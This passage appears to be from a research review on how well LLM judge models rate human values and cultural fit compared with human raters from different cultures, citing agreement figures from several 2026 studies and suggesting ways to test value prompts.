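On the first two criteria, which Mukherjee and colleagues treat as subjective, the judge models' ratings agree with one another as much as people's ratings do, but they agree far less with people's ratings. Averaging more judges doesn't help, because the average moves towards what the judges have in common. The gap is much smaller for task quality, where a rater can check whether an answer meets the requirements. These criteria are not values, but a rating for tradition is also hard to check, so a second judge model may miss the same things as the first.

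The form of the rating matters too. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) had several models rate texts from −10 to 10 on Schwartz's values, and in 48% of cases the models disagreed about whether a text supported or opposed the value. When the models ranked texts against one another instead, disagreement fell to 29% and the results matched human labels better. Value prompts could be tested the same way, for example by asking a judge which of two responses reflects tradition more.

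### Whether judges score values as people from different cultures do

Judge models do fairly well when the prompt tells them what a culture expects. In *The Culture Within* (2026), human annotators and two judge models were given a country, a documented norm, a situation and a response, and decided whether the response followed the norm. The annotators agreed with the judges on about 86% of 105 annotations. When they disagreed, the judge was usually stricter. *CURE* (2025) reports correlations of 0.72 to 0.81 between a judge model and trained annotators who rated cultural understanding using the same criteria.

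Of the 78 responses with large disagreements in *CURE*, about a third involved conflicting norms where the judge missed an unstated cultural priority. In about a quarter, the judge mistook length for logical consistency. Verbosity and coherence are separate values in Jiang and colleagues' helpful set, so a judge that makes this mistake would count length toward both.

People don't always agree on which value a description fits. In *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), three people and GPT-5.4 matched short descriptions to values. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was between 0.40 and 0.52 for pairs of people and between 0.42 and 0.63 for each person and the model. The model therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, but neither level of agreement was very high. A difference of 0.05 between two prompts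 looks small given that much disagreement, even if averaging over many responses removes some of the noise.

A judge can also rate some values well and others poorly. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) used two judges to rate responses for individualism, autonomy, deference to authority and family orientation. One of them, Llama 3.3 70B, rated nearly every response neutral on the last three, so the study dropped those ratings. An average over a value set would have hidden this problem, because a judge that rates every response 3 for family orientation adds the same amount to every method's score.

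Results are less encouraging when members of a culture supply the standard. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), representatives of five African communities rated how well AI-generated stories fitted their culture, and five judge models, including GPT-5.5, rated the same stories. No judge performed consistently across all five communities. The judges were best calibrated for the Hausa stories. For the AmaXhosa stories, no judge's ratings had a statistically significant correlation with the representatives' ratings after correction for multiple tests. The human ratings also varied in quality, with agreement among the representatives at 0.81 for Hausa but only 0.33 for Xichangana. The Xichangana representatives found most of the stories inadequate but differed on the details.

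Telling a judge to adopt a cultural perspective may not solve the problem. *Jury Duty* (2026) compared ratings from judges that assess images and text with ratings from groups of people from different cultures. The judges matched some groups better than others, and giving them cultural personas or examples of a group's own ratings didn't remove the difference. The paper recommends reporting a judge's agreement with each group separately. For the Confucian set, researchers could recruit raters in China, South Korea and Vietnam, and raters elsewhere who know the tradition only from its definitions, and check whether PICACO still comes first for each group.
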